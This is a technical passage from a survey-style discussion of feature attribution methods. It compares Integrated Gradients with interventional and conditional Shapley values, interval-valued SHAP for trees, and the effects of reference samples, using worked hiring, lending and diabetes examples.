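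Computing ordinary IG requires the scores just beside the diagonal path, though not those at distant corners. A partial derivative measures how the score changes when one feature moves and the others stay still, and such a move leaves the diagonal immediately. Merrill and colleagues also offer a plain-language version of the axiom, under which no scores outside the path are needed, but that version is false even for ordinary IG.

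### What data along the line cannot settle

This dependence leads to the main objection to the straight path. Consider the function

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\sin\big(k(x_1-x_2)\big),$$

with (0,0) as the reference point and (1,1) as the explained point. The two features are equal all along the diagonal, so the score is 0 at every point on it, and the attributions must add up to 0.

The partial derivatives on the diagonal are $k$ and $-k$, so IG attributes $k$ to feature 1 and $-k$ to feature 2. The corner scores are $\sin k$ at (1,0) and $-\sin k$ at (0,1), so Shapley attributes $\sin k$ to feature 1 and $-\sin k$ to feature 2. With $k=100$, IG gives 100 and −100, although the score always stays between −1 and 1. Shapley gives about −0.51 and 0.51, which have the opposite signs to IG's attributions.

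Every value of $k$ fits the training points on the diagonal equally well, so those points cannot determine $k$. They determine how the score changes from one end of the line to the other, but dividing that change between the features depends on how the score changes *across* the line. A path can therefore stay entirely within the data and still produce arbitrary attributions.

Decision trees have a similar problem. If all the training points lie exactly on the diagonal, a split on feature 1 and a split on feature 2 at the same threshold separate them equally well, and GIG credits whichever feature the tree uses. The two-cluster experiment largely avoided this problem because its clusters had a spread of 1/5 across the diagonal, which gave the classifier evidence about both features in the middle of the line, where most of the credit arises.

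A smaller wave shows how the weaknesses of the two methods differ. Adding $0.01\sin(1000(x_1-x_2))$ to any smooth model changes no score by more than 0.01, but it raises IG's attribution to feature 1 by 10 and lowers its attribution to feature 2 by 10. The Shapley attributions change by less than 0.01. They can change greatly only if some score they use does, but that score may be far from the data. Distant changes don't affect IG, but its attributions can change greatly while every score stays almost the same.

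Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove related results for both kinds of explanation in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on a random sample of data more than the prediction alone does. In one theorem, all the data lie on the diagonal of a square, and the model is constant on each cell of a grid and averages zero. Interventional Shapley values are then completely uninformative, because a model with different predictions on the data could have the same attributions if its scores off the diagonal were adjusted to compensate. The corner scores $a$ and $b$ can be adjusted in the same way.

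Günther and colleagues show that adding tiny wiggles to a linear function can make the gradient at the explained point uninformative. Limiting both the gradient's size and how fast it can change prevents this, but limiting its size alone does not. Although these theorems concern the gradient at one point and IG averages gradients along a line, the same remedy works for the sine wave. If the gradient can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, a wave of height 0.01 can have a $k$ of at most 10 and can shift each IG attribution by at most 0.1.

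How often trained networks behave like the sine wave is an empirical question. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes an image classifier whose score hardly changed over the last 70% of the straight line while the gradient stayed large, so the gradient there must have pointed mostly across the line. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022), Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues trained a network to more than 99% accuracy on digit images that had 1,024 pixels but varied in only 10 independent ways. They divided the network's attributions into a part that followed the data's directions of variation and a part at right angles to them. The second part consisted of seemingly unrelated spots, so high accuracy had not made the gradients sensible away from the data. IG did better than the raw gradient on all six of their datasets, which suggests that IG removes some of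 this noise but not all.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proposes giving less weight to gradients near the reference point, which reduces random fluctuations that differ from step to step. This cannot help in the sine example, because the gradient there is the same at every step, so the attributions stay proportional to $k$ under any weighting.

The straight line also depends on how an analyst records the features. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that replacing a feature with a nonlinear function of itself, such as income with its logarithm, bends the straight path but leaves interventional Shapley unchanged. In the earlier example of $x_1x_2^2$, IG gave the features 1/3 and 2/3. If the analyst stores the square of feature 2 instead, the same model becomes a simple product, and IG gives each feature 1/2. Shapley gives each feature 1/2 in both cases. So a claim that the straight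 line stays closest to the data holds only for a particular choice of scales.

### Is the straight line an inaccurate shortcut?

Some researchers treat the Shapley value as the correct answer and IG as an approximation to it. In *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that IG takes a "shortcut" past the hybrid points and may therefore give inaccurate attributions to individual features. They propose using hybrid points as additional reference points for IG and averaging the results.

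The paper tested this in small grid worlds where an agent moves towards a goal. The features were 12 or 20 of the agent's possible steps, each either included or left out. Over ten runs, the paper's method ranked the steps closer to their true Shapley ranking than IG did with a zero, average or random reference point. This is good evidence that the method approximates Shapley values, but poor evidence that Shapley values are the right target elsewhere, because the test used them as the standard of accuracy. Grid worlds also suit Shapley values unusually well, since a step cannot be half included.

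For the true function in the two-cluster experiment, IG's attributions of 0.503 and 0.497 are exact Aumann–Shapley values, which economists have long studied separately from Shapley values. It is therefore wrong to call IG inaccurate because its attributions differ from the Shapley values, 1 and 0. Applied to the same function, Liu and colleagues' procedure gives about 0.50 to feature 1 and 0.25 to feature 2 on average, which matches neither method. These add up to only 0.75 because one of the extra reference points, (1,0), already has a score of 1. The procedure also depends on the scores at the empty corners, which IG's straight-line path avoided.

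Imperfect training can add to the disagreement between the two methods. In simulations with evenly spread data, Feng and colleagues compared the methods on the original functions and on neural networks trained to imitate them. The methods agree exactly on the original function without interactions, so any difference on its network came from imperfect training, and that difference was small. For the function with interactions, training did not make the differences substantially larger.

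Ward and colleagues suggest choosing the path according to which changes make sense in the application. Shapley suits features that can only switch completely from one value to another, while the straight line suits features that can change gradually and together. They also outline a third option: estimate how likely each small change is, then follow the most probable route from the reference point to the explained point. This route could bend around an empty region that both the edges and the diagonal would cross. They do not test the idea, and it would require a reliable model of how real cases change, which a lender with one record per applicant does not have.

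## Tree models: intervals for a few unlabelled training points

In the two-cluster experiment, the Shapley attributions moved because retraining changed the classifier's scores at hybrid points. With a decision tree, a developer can estimate part of this sensitivity without retraining. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, calculate an interval around each Shapley attribution that shows how far it could move if a few extra training points of unknown class landed in the leaves of a fixed tree. They keep the tree fixed because people such as doctors may have spent time learning its structure and would rather not replace it whenever new data arrive.

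Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov (2021) had already derived intervals for Shapley values in *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions*, using classifiers whose class probabilities are uncertain. They measured a feature's contribution by how much closer the feature brings the predicted probabilities to the final prediction, not by the change in score. Their intervals therefore need not contain the ordinary Shapley attribution, whereas those of Zhu and colleagues always do.

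### The interval for one leaf

Suppose a leaf holds $N$ training points, of which $n$ belong to the class in question. Its score is $n/N$. If $m$ points of unknown class join the leaf, the new score is lowest when none of them belongs to the class and highest when all of them do:

$$\frac{n}{N+m}\;\le\; w\;\le\;\frac{n+m}{N+m}.$$

The width of this interval is $m/(N+m)$, which depends on the size of the leaf but not on its mix of classes. The first leaf below is an example from Zhu and colleagues, and the second is a sparse leaf for comparison. Each leaf gains one unlabelled point.

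| Points in the leaf | Points in the class | Score | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0.333 | 0.328 to 0.344 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 to 0.667 | 0.333 |

The same formula comes from the imprecise Dirichlet model, which Walley introduced in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996) for problems with no prior information, such as predicting the colour of the next marble from a bag of unknown contents. In that model, $m$ is the strength of the prior and any score inside the interval is possible, whereas one real training point would move the score to one end of the interval or the other.

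### From leaf scores to attributions

A tree's score at a hybrid point is the score of the leaf in which the point lands. Each interventional Shapley attribution is therefore a weighted sum of leaf scores:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\ell} a_{i,\ell}\,w_\ell,\qquad a_{i,\ell}=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\big[q_\ell(S\cup\{i\})-q_\ell(S)\big].$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and $q_\ell(S)$ is the share of reference points whose hybrids land in leaf $\ell$ when the features in $S$ are set to their values in the explained input. The weight $a_{i,\ell}$ is the average change in that share when feature $i$ is also switched. It is positive if the switch moves hybrids into the leaf on average and negative if it moves them out.

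The lender's tree from the discussion of GIG has three leaves. With (0,0) as the reference point and (10,10) as the explained point, the weights are:

| Leaf | Score | Weight for income | Weight for collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income below 4 | 0.2 | −1 | 0 |
| Income above 4, collateral below 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Income above 4, collateral above 7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attribution (weighted sum) | | 0.5 | 0.2 |

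Switching income always moves the input out of the first leaf. The input moves to the second leaf if income switches first, and to the third if collateral has already switched. Each column of weights sums to zero because an input that leaves one leaf must enter another.

Neither applicant is in the second leaf, but the hybrid point (10,0) is. If that leaf held only two training points, one from each class, adding one point could move its score by 1/6. The attribution to income would then move by 1/12, or about 0.08, and the attribution to collateral by the same amount in the opposite direction. For collateral, that is a change of about 40%.

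Laberge and Pequignot (2022) prove a shortcut for the weights in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*. If a hybrid point must take $p$ features from the explained point and $r$ from the reference point to reach a leaf, each of the $p$ features has weight $(p-1)!\,r!/(p+r)!$ and each of the $r$ features has weight $-p!\,(r-1)!/(p+r)!$. All other features have weight zero. In the second leaf above, $p$ and $r$ are both 1, so the weights are 0.5 and −0.5. Software can do this for one reference point at a time and average the results, as Chen, Lundberg and Lee explain in *Understanding Shapley value explanation algorithms for trees*.

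A sparse leaf matters only if hybrid points reach it. Laberge and Pequignot show that a leaf's weights are zero if the explained point and the reference point both fail the same test on the way to it. The weights are also zero if one test on a feature requires the explained value and another requires the reference value. For example, a leaf for incomes between 4 and 6 has no effect on a comparison between incomes of 0 and 10, since every hybrid point has an income of either 0 or 10. But GIG follows a straight line that passes through that range, so the leaf can affect its attributions.

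### Placing the added points

Users cannot sensibly choose how many points to add to each leaf, so they choose a total, $s$. Zhu and colleagues offer two ways to spread these points over the leaves.

The pessimistic version looks for the worst case. For the lower end of the interval, it places the $s$ points, and chooses their classes, so that the attribution falls as far as possible. In a leaf with positive weight, the added points should lie outside the class, and in a leaf with negative weight they should belong to it. With $m$ added points, a leaf lowers the attribution by

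$$\alpha\,\frac{m}{N+m},\qquad \alpha=\begin{cases}a\,w & \text{if } a\ge 0,\\ |a|\,(1-w) & \text{if } a<0.\end{cases}$$

The first added point lowers the attribution by $\alpha/(N+1)$, and each further point in the same leaf has a smaller effect. For the same $\alpha$, the first point lowers the attribution about twenty times as much in a leaf of 2 points as in a leaf of 60.

Because the effects shrink in this way, the software can place the points one at a time, always choosing the leaf where the next point has the largest effect. *Resource Allocation Based on Past Incident Patterns* (2026) says it is well known that this greedy procedure is optimal for problems of this form. Six points can fall into 100 leaves in about 1.6 billion ways, but the greedy procedure needs at most 600 comparisons. The upper end of the interval requires a separate search, which may put the points in different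 leaves.

In Zhu and colleagues' worked example, four leaves hold 60, 50, 30 and 50 training points and have $\alpha$ values of 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. The procedure adds six points to these leaves (3, 0, 1 and 2, respectively), which lowers the attribution by 0.0575. The smallest leaf gets only one point because it has the smallest $\alpha$.

The averaging version places the points at random and averages the interval's endpoints over all placements. It needs no search either, because the expected total effect is the sum of the leaves' expected effects, and the number of points in each leaf follows a binomial distribution. In the worked example, if a point's chance of falling in a leaf is proportional to the leaf's size, the average reduction is 0.0558.

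Those probabilities hide how fragile sparse leaves are. If the tree has $T$ training points, an added point falls in a leaf of size $N$ with probability $N/T$ and then lowers the attribution by $\alpha/(N+1)$. The expected effect is close to $\alpha/T$ for a leaf of almost any size, and slightly smaller for the sparsest. These probabilities are reasonable if new cases will resemble the old ones. A developer worried about a few unusual cases should use the pessimistic version, or give every leaf the same probability, which Zhu and colleagues also suggest.

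### Two patients

Zhu and colleagues trained a tree of depth 6 to predict diabetes from eight clinical variables, using a dataset of 768 patients. The tree's test accuracy was 0.76. They then explained its predictions for two patients, using two added points. Patient 1 is 21 years old, and the tree predicts no diabetes. Patient 2 is 51, with much higher blood glucose, and the tree predicts diabetes. The intervals below are for the absolute value of each attribution.

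| Patient | Feature | Attribution | Pessimistic interval | Averaging interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Glucose | −0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 | 0.135 to 0.138 |
| 1 | BMI | −0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 | 0.128 to 0.131 |
| 1 | Age | −0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 | 0.057 to 0.060 |
| 2 | Glucose | +0.357 | 0.334 to 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.359 |
| 2 | Diabetes pedigree | +0.108 | 0.099 to 0.114 | 0.107 to 0.109 |
| 2 | BMI | −0.093 | 0.084 to 0.095 | 0.092 to 0.094 |

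Most of these intervals are narrow, with the exception of Patient 1's age, whose pessimistic interval is 0.020 wide, a third of the attribution. For Patient 2, glucose is clearly the most important feature. For Patient 1, glucose and BMI are both clearly more important than age, but the pessimistic intervals for glucose and BMI overlap, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that either could rank first.

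Two features' intervals can overlap even when the order of their attributions is certain, because the two ends of an interval can require different leaf scores, while one set of leaf scores has to apply to both features. In the lender's tree, the third leaf has a weight of 0.5 for both income and collateral, so a change in its score raises or lowers both attributions equally. Income's attribution therefore stays 0.3 above collateral's, however uncertain that leaf is and however much the intervals overlap. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this problem elsewhere in the paper and propose calculating an interval for the difference between the two attributions, using $a_{i,\ell}-a_{j,\ell}$ as the weights. They leave a detailed study of this for future work. Separate intervals still confirm the order when they don't overlap.

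The widths also reflect a cautious choice of minimum leaf size. Zhu and colleagues chose it from 5, 10 and 20 in their experiments, so two added points could widen a leaf's interval to at most 2/7. Scikit-learn's defaults allow leaves with a single example, where the same two points could widen the interval to 2/3.

### Comparison with retraining

To see whether the intervals predict what happens when the model really changes, Zhu and colleagues retrained each model 100 times on bootstrap samples, which draw training examples at random with replacement. For each test case, they ranked the features by the width of their pessimistic intervals and by how much their attributions varied across the retrained models. They report the average rank correlation with two added points:

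| Dataset | Cases | Features | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 34 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Mortality | 14,264 | 79 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Using one or three added points changed the correlations by at most 0.01. The results are probably weaker for single trees because a bootstrap sample can change a tree's early splits, which the intervals hold fixed. Such changes matter less in a forest.

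The correlations for forests are high, but they show only which features vary most, not by how much. Each bootstrap sample omits about 37% of the training examples, which disturbs the training set far more than adding two points does. Large attributions also tend to vary more than small ones under any disturbance, and the experiment doesn't test whether the intervals are a better guide to this variation than attribution size. The pessimistic widths rank the features in the same order as attribution size does for Patient 2 but not for Patient 1, so the intervals can add information, but the correlations don't measure how much.

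The main advantage of interval-valued SHAP is that it needs only one trained model, which saves computation. *RoSHAP* (2026) measures the variability of attributions by refitting the model on bootstrap samples, so the computation it needs grows with the number of refits.

In random forests, the intervals were wider for cases that were hard to classify, where the two class probabilities were close. The correlation between average interval width and the gap between the probabilities ranged from −0.46 for breast cancer to −0.74 for diabetes. An even mix of classes in a leaf doesn't by itself widen the leaf's interval, so this result doesn't follow from the formula alone.

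Zhu and colleagues also tried to use the intervals to find uninformative features. Trees can give credit to irrelevant features with many categories, because these offer many ways to split off small groups that differ by chance. Using only the lower end of the interval for each attribution's size should reduce this credit. They tested this in a simulation with 2,000 examples and 50 features, five of them informative. A score of 1 would mean that every informative feature ranked above every uninformative one. Ordinary SHAP scored 0.82, this pessimistic version scored 0.83, and a method that uses examples left out of each tree's training scored 0.85. A gain of 0.01 over five repetitions is too small to show that the intervals help.

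### What a fixed tree leaves out

The calculation is exact for a single tree but not for a forest. A new training point lands in one leaf of every tree, so those leaves must overlap. To save time, Zhu and colleagues choose the worst leaf in each tree separately, even if no input could reach all of them at once. The pessimistic interval for a forest can therefore be too wide, while the averaging interval can be wrong in either direction. The leaf interval does not apply directly to boosted trees, because their leaf values are corrections to earlier trees rather than class proportions.

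The weights also stay fixed, and whether that is realistic depends on the software's settings. According to the SHAP documentation, the interventional mode takes a separate reference sample. If that sample doesn't change, adding training points doesn't change the weights in a fixed tree. The path-dependent mode instead uses the number of training points that went down each branch. If a split sends 2 of 62 training points into a sparse leaf, adding two more there would raise that branch's share from 3% to 6%. The intervals don't include this change.

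The largest omission is that a fixed tree cannot grow new leaves. A leaf with 60 training points may cover a dense cluster and a wide empty area beside it, where the hybrid points may land. If the leaf's score is 1/3, adding one point there raises it to at most 0.344. With a weight of 0.5, the attribution would change by less than 0.01. A retrained tree could give the new point its own leaf with a score of 1, and if the hybrid points land in that leaf, the attribution could change by 0.33. A narrow interval therefore doesn't rule out a shift like the one in the two-cluster experiment.

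## A hiring example: adding rare points to the reference sample

The two-cluster experiment changed the training data and kept the reference sample fixed. This example keeps the model fixed and adds rare points to the reference sample, a case simple enough to calculate exactly. The model, from *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019), scores applicants for a job with a moving company using two yes-or-no features, whether they are male and whether they lift well. Men who lift well score 1 ("hire") and everyone else scores 0.

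### One comparison at a time

The explained point is a man who lifts well. There are only four kinds of applicant to compare him with, and the Shapley attributions for each comparison are easy to work out:

| Reference applicant | Share of applicants | Credit to being male | Credit to lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, poor lifter | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Woman, good lifter | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Man, poor lifter | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
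| Man, good lifter | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each credit by its share and adding the results gives 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. The total is 0.5, which is the man's score of 1 minus the average score of 0.5.

KernelSHAP, a widely used implementation, averages in a different order. For each set of features, it first averages the scores over all reference points and then applies the Shapley formula to these averages. Merrick and Taly prove that the result is the same. This holds because the Shapley formula only adds and subtracts scores with fixed weights. An attribution over a reference sample is therefore the average of the attributions for its individual points.

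The same is true of IG. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) calls the averaged version expected gradients. Conditional Shapley does not split up this way, because the data points it uses depend on which features are already known.

### Adding women who lift well

No woman in the applicant population lifts well. Suppose an analyst adds such women to the reference sample until they carry 5% of the weight. The other groups shrink to 95% of their former weight, and the attributions become

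$$0.95\times0.05+0.05\times1=0.0975,\qquad 0.95\times0.45+0.05\times0=0.4275.$$

The credit for being male almost doubles, although the model and the explained score have not changed.

A uniform reference sample gives each of the four groups a weight of 25%, which makes both attributions 0.375. Merrick and Taly consider this split intuitively correct, because the model treats the two features alike and the explained applicant has the value 1 for both. But the symmetry axiom, as Sundararajan and Najmi state it, also requires the two features to have equal values in the reference point. A man who lifts poorly doesn't meet this condition, so the split of 0.05 and 0.45 doesn't break any axiom. It reflects how most rejected applicants in this population are men who lift poorly. For an auditor looking for sex discrimination, though, 0.05 is misleadingly small. The most useful comparison is with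 a woman who lifts well, and the observed population contains none.

Merrick and Taly prove that a feature the model ignores receives zero credit under every reference sample, so adding reference points cannot give it credit. Their second model hires every man, whether or not he lifts well. With this model, the same 5% addition raises the credit for being male from 0.10 to 0.145, while the credit for lifting stays at 0.

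A trained classifier would have to extrapolate to score women who lift well, since its training data contains none. If it gives them a score of $b$ instead of 0, the credit for being male is $0.05(1-b)$ with the observed population and $0.0975(1-b)$ after adding these women. Their score affects the credit even when they have no weight in the reference sample, because they are a hybrid point in the comparison with women who lift poorly. Adding them nearly doubles that effect.

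Such points can also enter a reference sample without anyone choosing them. Quantitative Input Influence, another Shapley method that Merrick and Taly examine, draws each missing feature separately from its own column. Women make up 10% of the applicants and good lifters 50%, so it gives women who lift well a weight of 5%. Its attributions are 0.075 for gender and 0.475 for lifting.

### Confidence intervals

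Because the attribution is an average, its sampling error is easy to estimate. With $N$ reference points drawn at random, Merrick and Taly's 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar\phi_i\pm\frac{1.96\,s_i}{\sqrt N},$$

where $\bar\phi_i$ is the average attribution to feature $i$ and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of its single-reference attributions. This needs no extra Shapley calculations if the software keeps the attribution for each reference point. The formula can also cover the noise from sampling the orders in which features switch, provided that the software draws the orders independently of the reference points and that its estimates are right on average. Merrick and Taly know of no proof that KernelSHAP's regression shortcut meets the second condition.

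The intervals can be very wide at ordinary sample sizes. Merrick and Taly trained boosted trees to predict hourly bike rentals and explained a prediction of 210 rentals. The interval for the attribution to hour of day ran from −36 to 15 with 100 reference points, and from 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set. Making an interval ten times narrower takes about a hundred times as many reference points.

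A confidence interval doesn't account for a change in the reference population. In the hiring example, the single-reference credits for being male have a standard deviation of 0.15, so a sample of 100 applicants would typically give an interval of about 0.02 to 0.08. After the 5% addition, the attribution is 0.0975, which is outside that interval. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that a different reference distribution defines a different target, so the new value is not simply a noisier estimate of the old one.

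### The weight rule

The calculation for the 5% addition works for any added points. If they carry a share $e$ of the new sample's weight, the old average keeps a share of $1-e$, and the attribution moves by

$$\phi_i^{\text{new}}-\phi_i^{\text{old}}=e\,\big(\phi_i^{\text{added}}-\phi_i^{\text{old}}\big).$$

Here $\phi_i^{\text{added}}$ is the average attribution when only the added points serve as references. An analyst can calculate it once and then find the effect of any weight without running the model again.

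The formula doesn't depend on how rare the added points are. In the hiring example, giving another 5% of the weight to men who lift poorly, who are already common, raises the credit for lifting by 0.0275. Giving it to women who lift well, who are rare, lowers the credit by only 0.0225. *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of reference data matters little unless the data differ substantially from the training distribution. The formula supports half of this, since added points that resemble the old sample have little effect because their average attribution is about the same. But unusual points also have little effect if their attributions are close to the old average.

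For probability scores and interventional Shapley, the shift has an upper limit. Switching one feature changes a probability by at most 1, so every single-reference attribution lies between −1 and 1. The gap in brackets is therefore at most 2, and the shift is at most $2e$. If points had joined the 600 reference points of the two-cluster experiment, the limits would have been:

| Points added | Weight $e$ | Largest possible shift, $2e$ |
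|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 14% | 0.29 |
| 200 | 25% | 0.50 |

The largest possible gap is $2-1/n$ rather than 2, because feature $i$ switches last in one order out of $n$. When it does, the change ends at the explained score, which is the same for old and added reference points. With two features, 200 added points could shift an attribution by at most 0.375.

Ward and colleagues left the scattered points out of the reference sample because they assumed the clustered population would always far outnumber the scattered one. Under that assumption, $e$ is close to zero, so including the scattered points at their true weight could have changed the Shapley attributions only slightly.

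This limit does not apply to training points. In the four-corner calculation, one training point that changed the classifier's score at an empty corner from 0 to 1 would move an attribution by 0.5. Adding the same point to a reference sample of 600 could move it by at most 2/601, or about 0.003.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves a related limit for changes to the model. If two models agree everywhere except in one region, their average scores over the hybrid points differ by at most $2B$ times the share of hybrid points in that region, where $B$ is the largest possible absolute value of a score. For probabilities, $2B$ can be replaced by 1, since two probabilities differ by at most 1. The limit depends on the share of hybrid points in the region, not on how many training points caused the change.

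*Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound on how much an average score can change when the reference sample changes. The bound is the model's largest output times a distance between the old and new samples. For added points, this distance is proportional to $e$, in line with the weight rule. But the bound is false as printed, because the distance shrinks when the data spread out. For example, two samples spread evenly over separate ranges of 100 units are only about 0.14 apart by this measure. If a classifier scores 0 throughout one range and 1 throughout the other, the average score changes by 1, but the bound is only about 0.14.

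Even within the $2e$ limit, a small weight on rare points can reorder the features. Merrick and Taly also explained why a model gave one person a low probability of earning more than 50,000 dollars a year. With the observed population as the reference, marital status had an attribution of −0.10, family relationship −0.04 and capital gains −0.03. With values drawn uniformly, capital gains had −0.79. This person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the data, but a uniform draw is almost never exactly zero. By the weight rule, mixing just 5% of these uniform points into the observed population would more than double the attribution to capital gains, to about −0.07, and move it from third to second. The uniform sample is a poor choice here, although it gave an attractive answer for two yes-or-no features.

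An average attribution near zero can also be sensitive to the choice of reference points. In the bike model, the hour of day had an average attribution of 3 rentals, but had the largest attribution in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. When Merrick and Taly sorted the reference points into clusters with similar attributions, the hour's attribution was 140 in a cluster with an average prediction of 28 rentals, and −247 in a cluster with an average prediction of 375. Giving the second cluster another 5% of the weight would change the average attribution from 3 to −9.5. The scores here are numbers of rentals, so the $2e$ limit doesn't apply.

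### Why log-odds have no such limit

Lin and colleagues set $B=1$ for classification models, which is right for probabilities but not for log-odds. A probability of 0.999 corresponds to log-odds of about 7, and log-odds rise without limit as the probability approaches 1.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and its log-odds of repayment are 0.1 times the amount by which income, in thousands of dollars, exceeds 40. The explained applicant earns 60,000 dollars, and all 99 reference applicants earn 40,000. One very rich applicant then joins the reference sample, with a weight of 1%:

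| Income of the added applicant | Attribution in probability | Attribution in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody added | 0.381 | 2.0 |
| 1,040,000 dollars | 0.376 | 1.0 |
| 10,040,000 dollars | 0.376 | −8.0 |

When the output is measured as a probability, the added applicant scores almost exactly 1 at either income, so the attribution barely changes. In log-odds, the applicant scores 100 at one income, which halves the attribution, and 1,000 at the other, which reverses its sign.

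Confidence intervals can fail to reveal this problem. If 1% of the population earns 1,040,000 dollars and everyone else earns 40,000, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no high earners. In that case, each single-reference attribution is 2, so the confidence interval has zero width around 2, although the average attribution over the population is 1.

Neural networks can behave the same way. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition on a ReLU network's weights, scaling up almost any input eventually drives the network's confidence towards 1, so the log-odds grow without limit. The theorem matters for features such as income, which have no natural ceiling, but doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values stay within a fixed range. Boosted trees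 have bounded log-odds because they have finitely many leaves, but the bound depends on the leaf values and can be far above 1.

Users may not realise which scale their attributions are on. According to its documentation, SHAP explains log-odds by default for XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers but probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests. For boosted trees, it can also explain probabilities in the interventional mode. The documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 random reference points. Using 1,000 would reduce the effect of the applicant with 1,040,000 dollars from 1.0 to 0.1.

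### What is left for the path to decide

Efficiency determines how much the total changes. If the added points have an average score of $\bar f_{\text{added}}$ and the old sample had $\bar f_{\text{old}}$, then

$$\sum_i\big(\phi_i^{\text{new}}-\phi_i^{\text{old}}\big)=-e\,\big(\bar f_{\text{added}}-\bar f_{\text{old}}\big).$$

The total rises by $0.05\times0.5=0.025$, with a gain of 0.0475 for being male and a loss of 0.0225 for lifting. IG, GIG and interventional Shapley must all produce the same change in the total and can differ only in how they divide it among the features.

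The total can stay the same while the attributions change. Suppose half of the added 5% are women who lift well and half are men who lift well. Their average score is 0.5, the same as before, so the total doesn't change. The credit for being male still rises from 0.05 to 0.0725, and the credit for lifting falls by the same amount. An analyst who monitored only the average score would miss this.

The straight path was steadier when the *training* data changed because it stayed near the clusters. It loses part of this advantage when the added points are references, since every path must start at the reference point. Suppose someone explains the point (1,1) in the two-cluster experiment with a reference point at the empty corner (0,1). If the clusters' spread of 1/5 is a standard deviation, the first 43% of the straight path lies more than two standard deviations from the line through the cluster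 centres. The two points differ only in feature 1, so the straight path and the Shapley path are identical, and both methods give feature 1 the whole score difference.

The loss is only partial because the other reference points keep their old paths. Suppose the original reference point is (0,0) and retraining changes the score at (0,1) by 0.4. With no weight on (0,1), IG's attribution to feature 1 doesn't change, while Shapley's changes by 0.2. With 25% of the weight on (0,1), IG's changes by 0.1 and Shapley's by 0.25, so IG is now affected, but still less than Shapley. IG also has no counterpart to the $2e$ limit, as the sine-wave example showed.

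With a fixed model, IG can even be less stable than Shapley. For the true function in the two-cluster experiment, with (0,0) as the only reference point, the two features' attributions are 0.503 and 0.497 under IG, and 1 and 0 under Shapley. Moving 25% of the reference weight from (0,0) to (0,1) leaves the total attribution at 1, because the function is 0 at both reference points. However, IG's attributions change to 0.627 and 0.373, while Shapley's stay the same because the Shapley paths already passed through (0,1).

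## A diabetes model: conditioning on sparse data

In the hiring example, interventional Shapley used the model's score for women who lift well, although the applicant population contained no such women. Conditional Shapley avoids such combinations, but it needs enough real people who share the explained person's known values. In sparse data, the explained person may be the only match, and the attributions then provide almost no information about the model.

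### Matching rows

Sundararajan and Najmi turn conditional Shapley into a procedure that starts with the average score of all the training rows, including the explained point. It goes through the features in some order. At each feature, it deletes the rows whose value differs from the explained point's, averages the scores of the remaining rows, and credits the feature with the change in the average. At the end, only rows identical to the explained point remain, so the credits add up to its score minus the overall average. A feature's attribution is its average credit over all orders.

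Every score in this calculation belongs to a real row, so there are no hybrid points. But suppose that each of the explained point's values is unique, as is likely with precise measurements. Whichever feature comes first, all the other rows disappear at once. That feature receives the whole difference and the later ones receive nothing. Each of the $n$ features comes first in the same number of orders, so

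$$\phi_i=\frac{f(x)-\bar f}{n}\quad\text{for every feature } i,$$

where $\bar f$ is the average score. A feature that dominates the model gets the same credit as one the model ignores, and efficiency still holds exactly.

These attributions can look very stable. In the two-cluster experiment, both features were continuous, so exact matching would have split the credit equally between them after every retraining, whatever the classifier had learned.

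### One rare row

Sundararajan and Najmi show the problem using a table of three rows, one of them rare. The model's score is the square of feature 2 and does not depend on feature 1.

| Probability | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e$ | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $(1-e)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1-e)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The point being explained is the rare row, (5,5). When $e$ is very small, the average score is about 2.5, which leaves 22.5 to divide between the two features. Knowing either feature is enough to identify the rare row, so conditional Shapley gives each feature half, or 11.25. Interventional Shapley gives feature 1 zero. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that a fairness auditor who sees a nonzero attribution like feature 1's 11.25 could wrongly conclude that a model uses a protected feature.

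Whether 11.25 is an error depends on what the table represents. If it describes the whole population, everyone with a 5 for feature 1 also has a 5 for feature 2, so feature 1 reveals the score and 11.25 is the correct conditional attribution. If the rare row is one observation from a larger population, the association may be a coincidence.

If the data contained a second rare row, (5,1), as common as the first, the average score among people with a 5 for feature 1 would be 13 instead of 25. The attribution to feature 1 would fall from 11.25 to 5.25, and feature 2 would receive the remaining 17.25.

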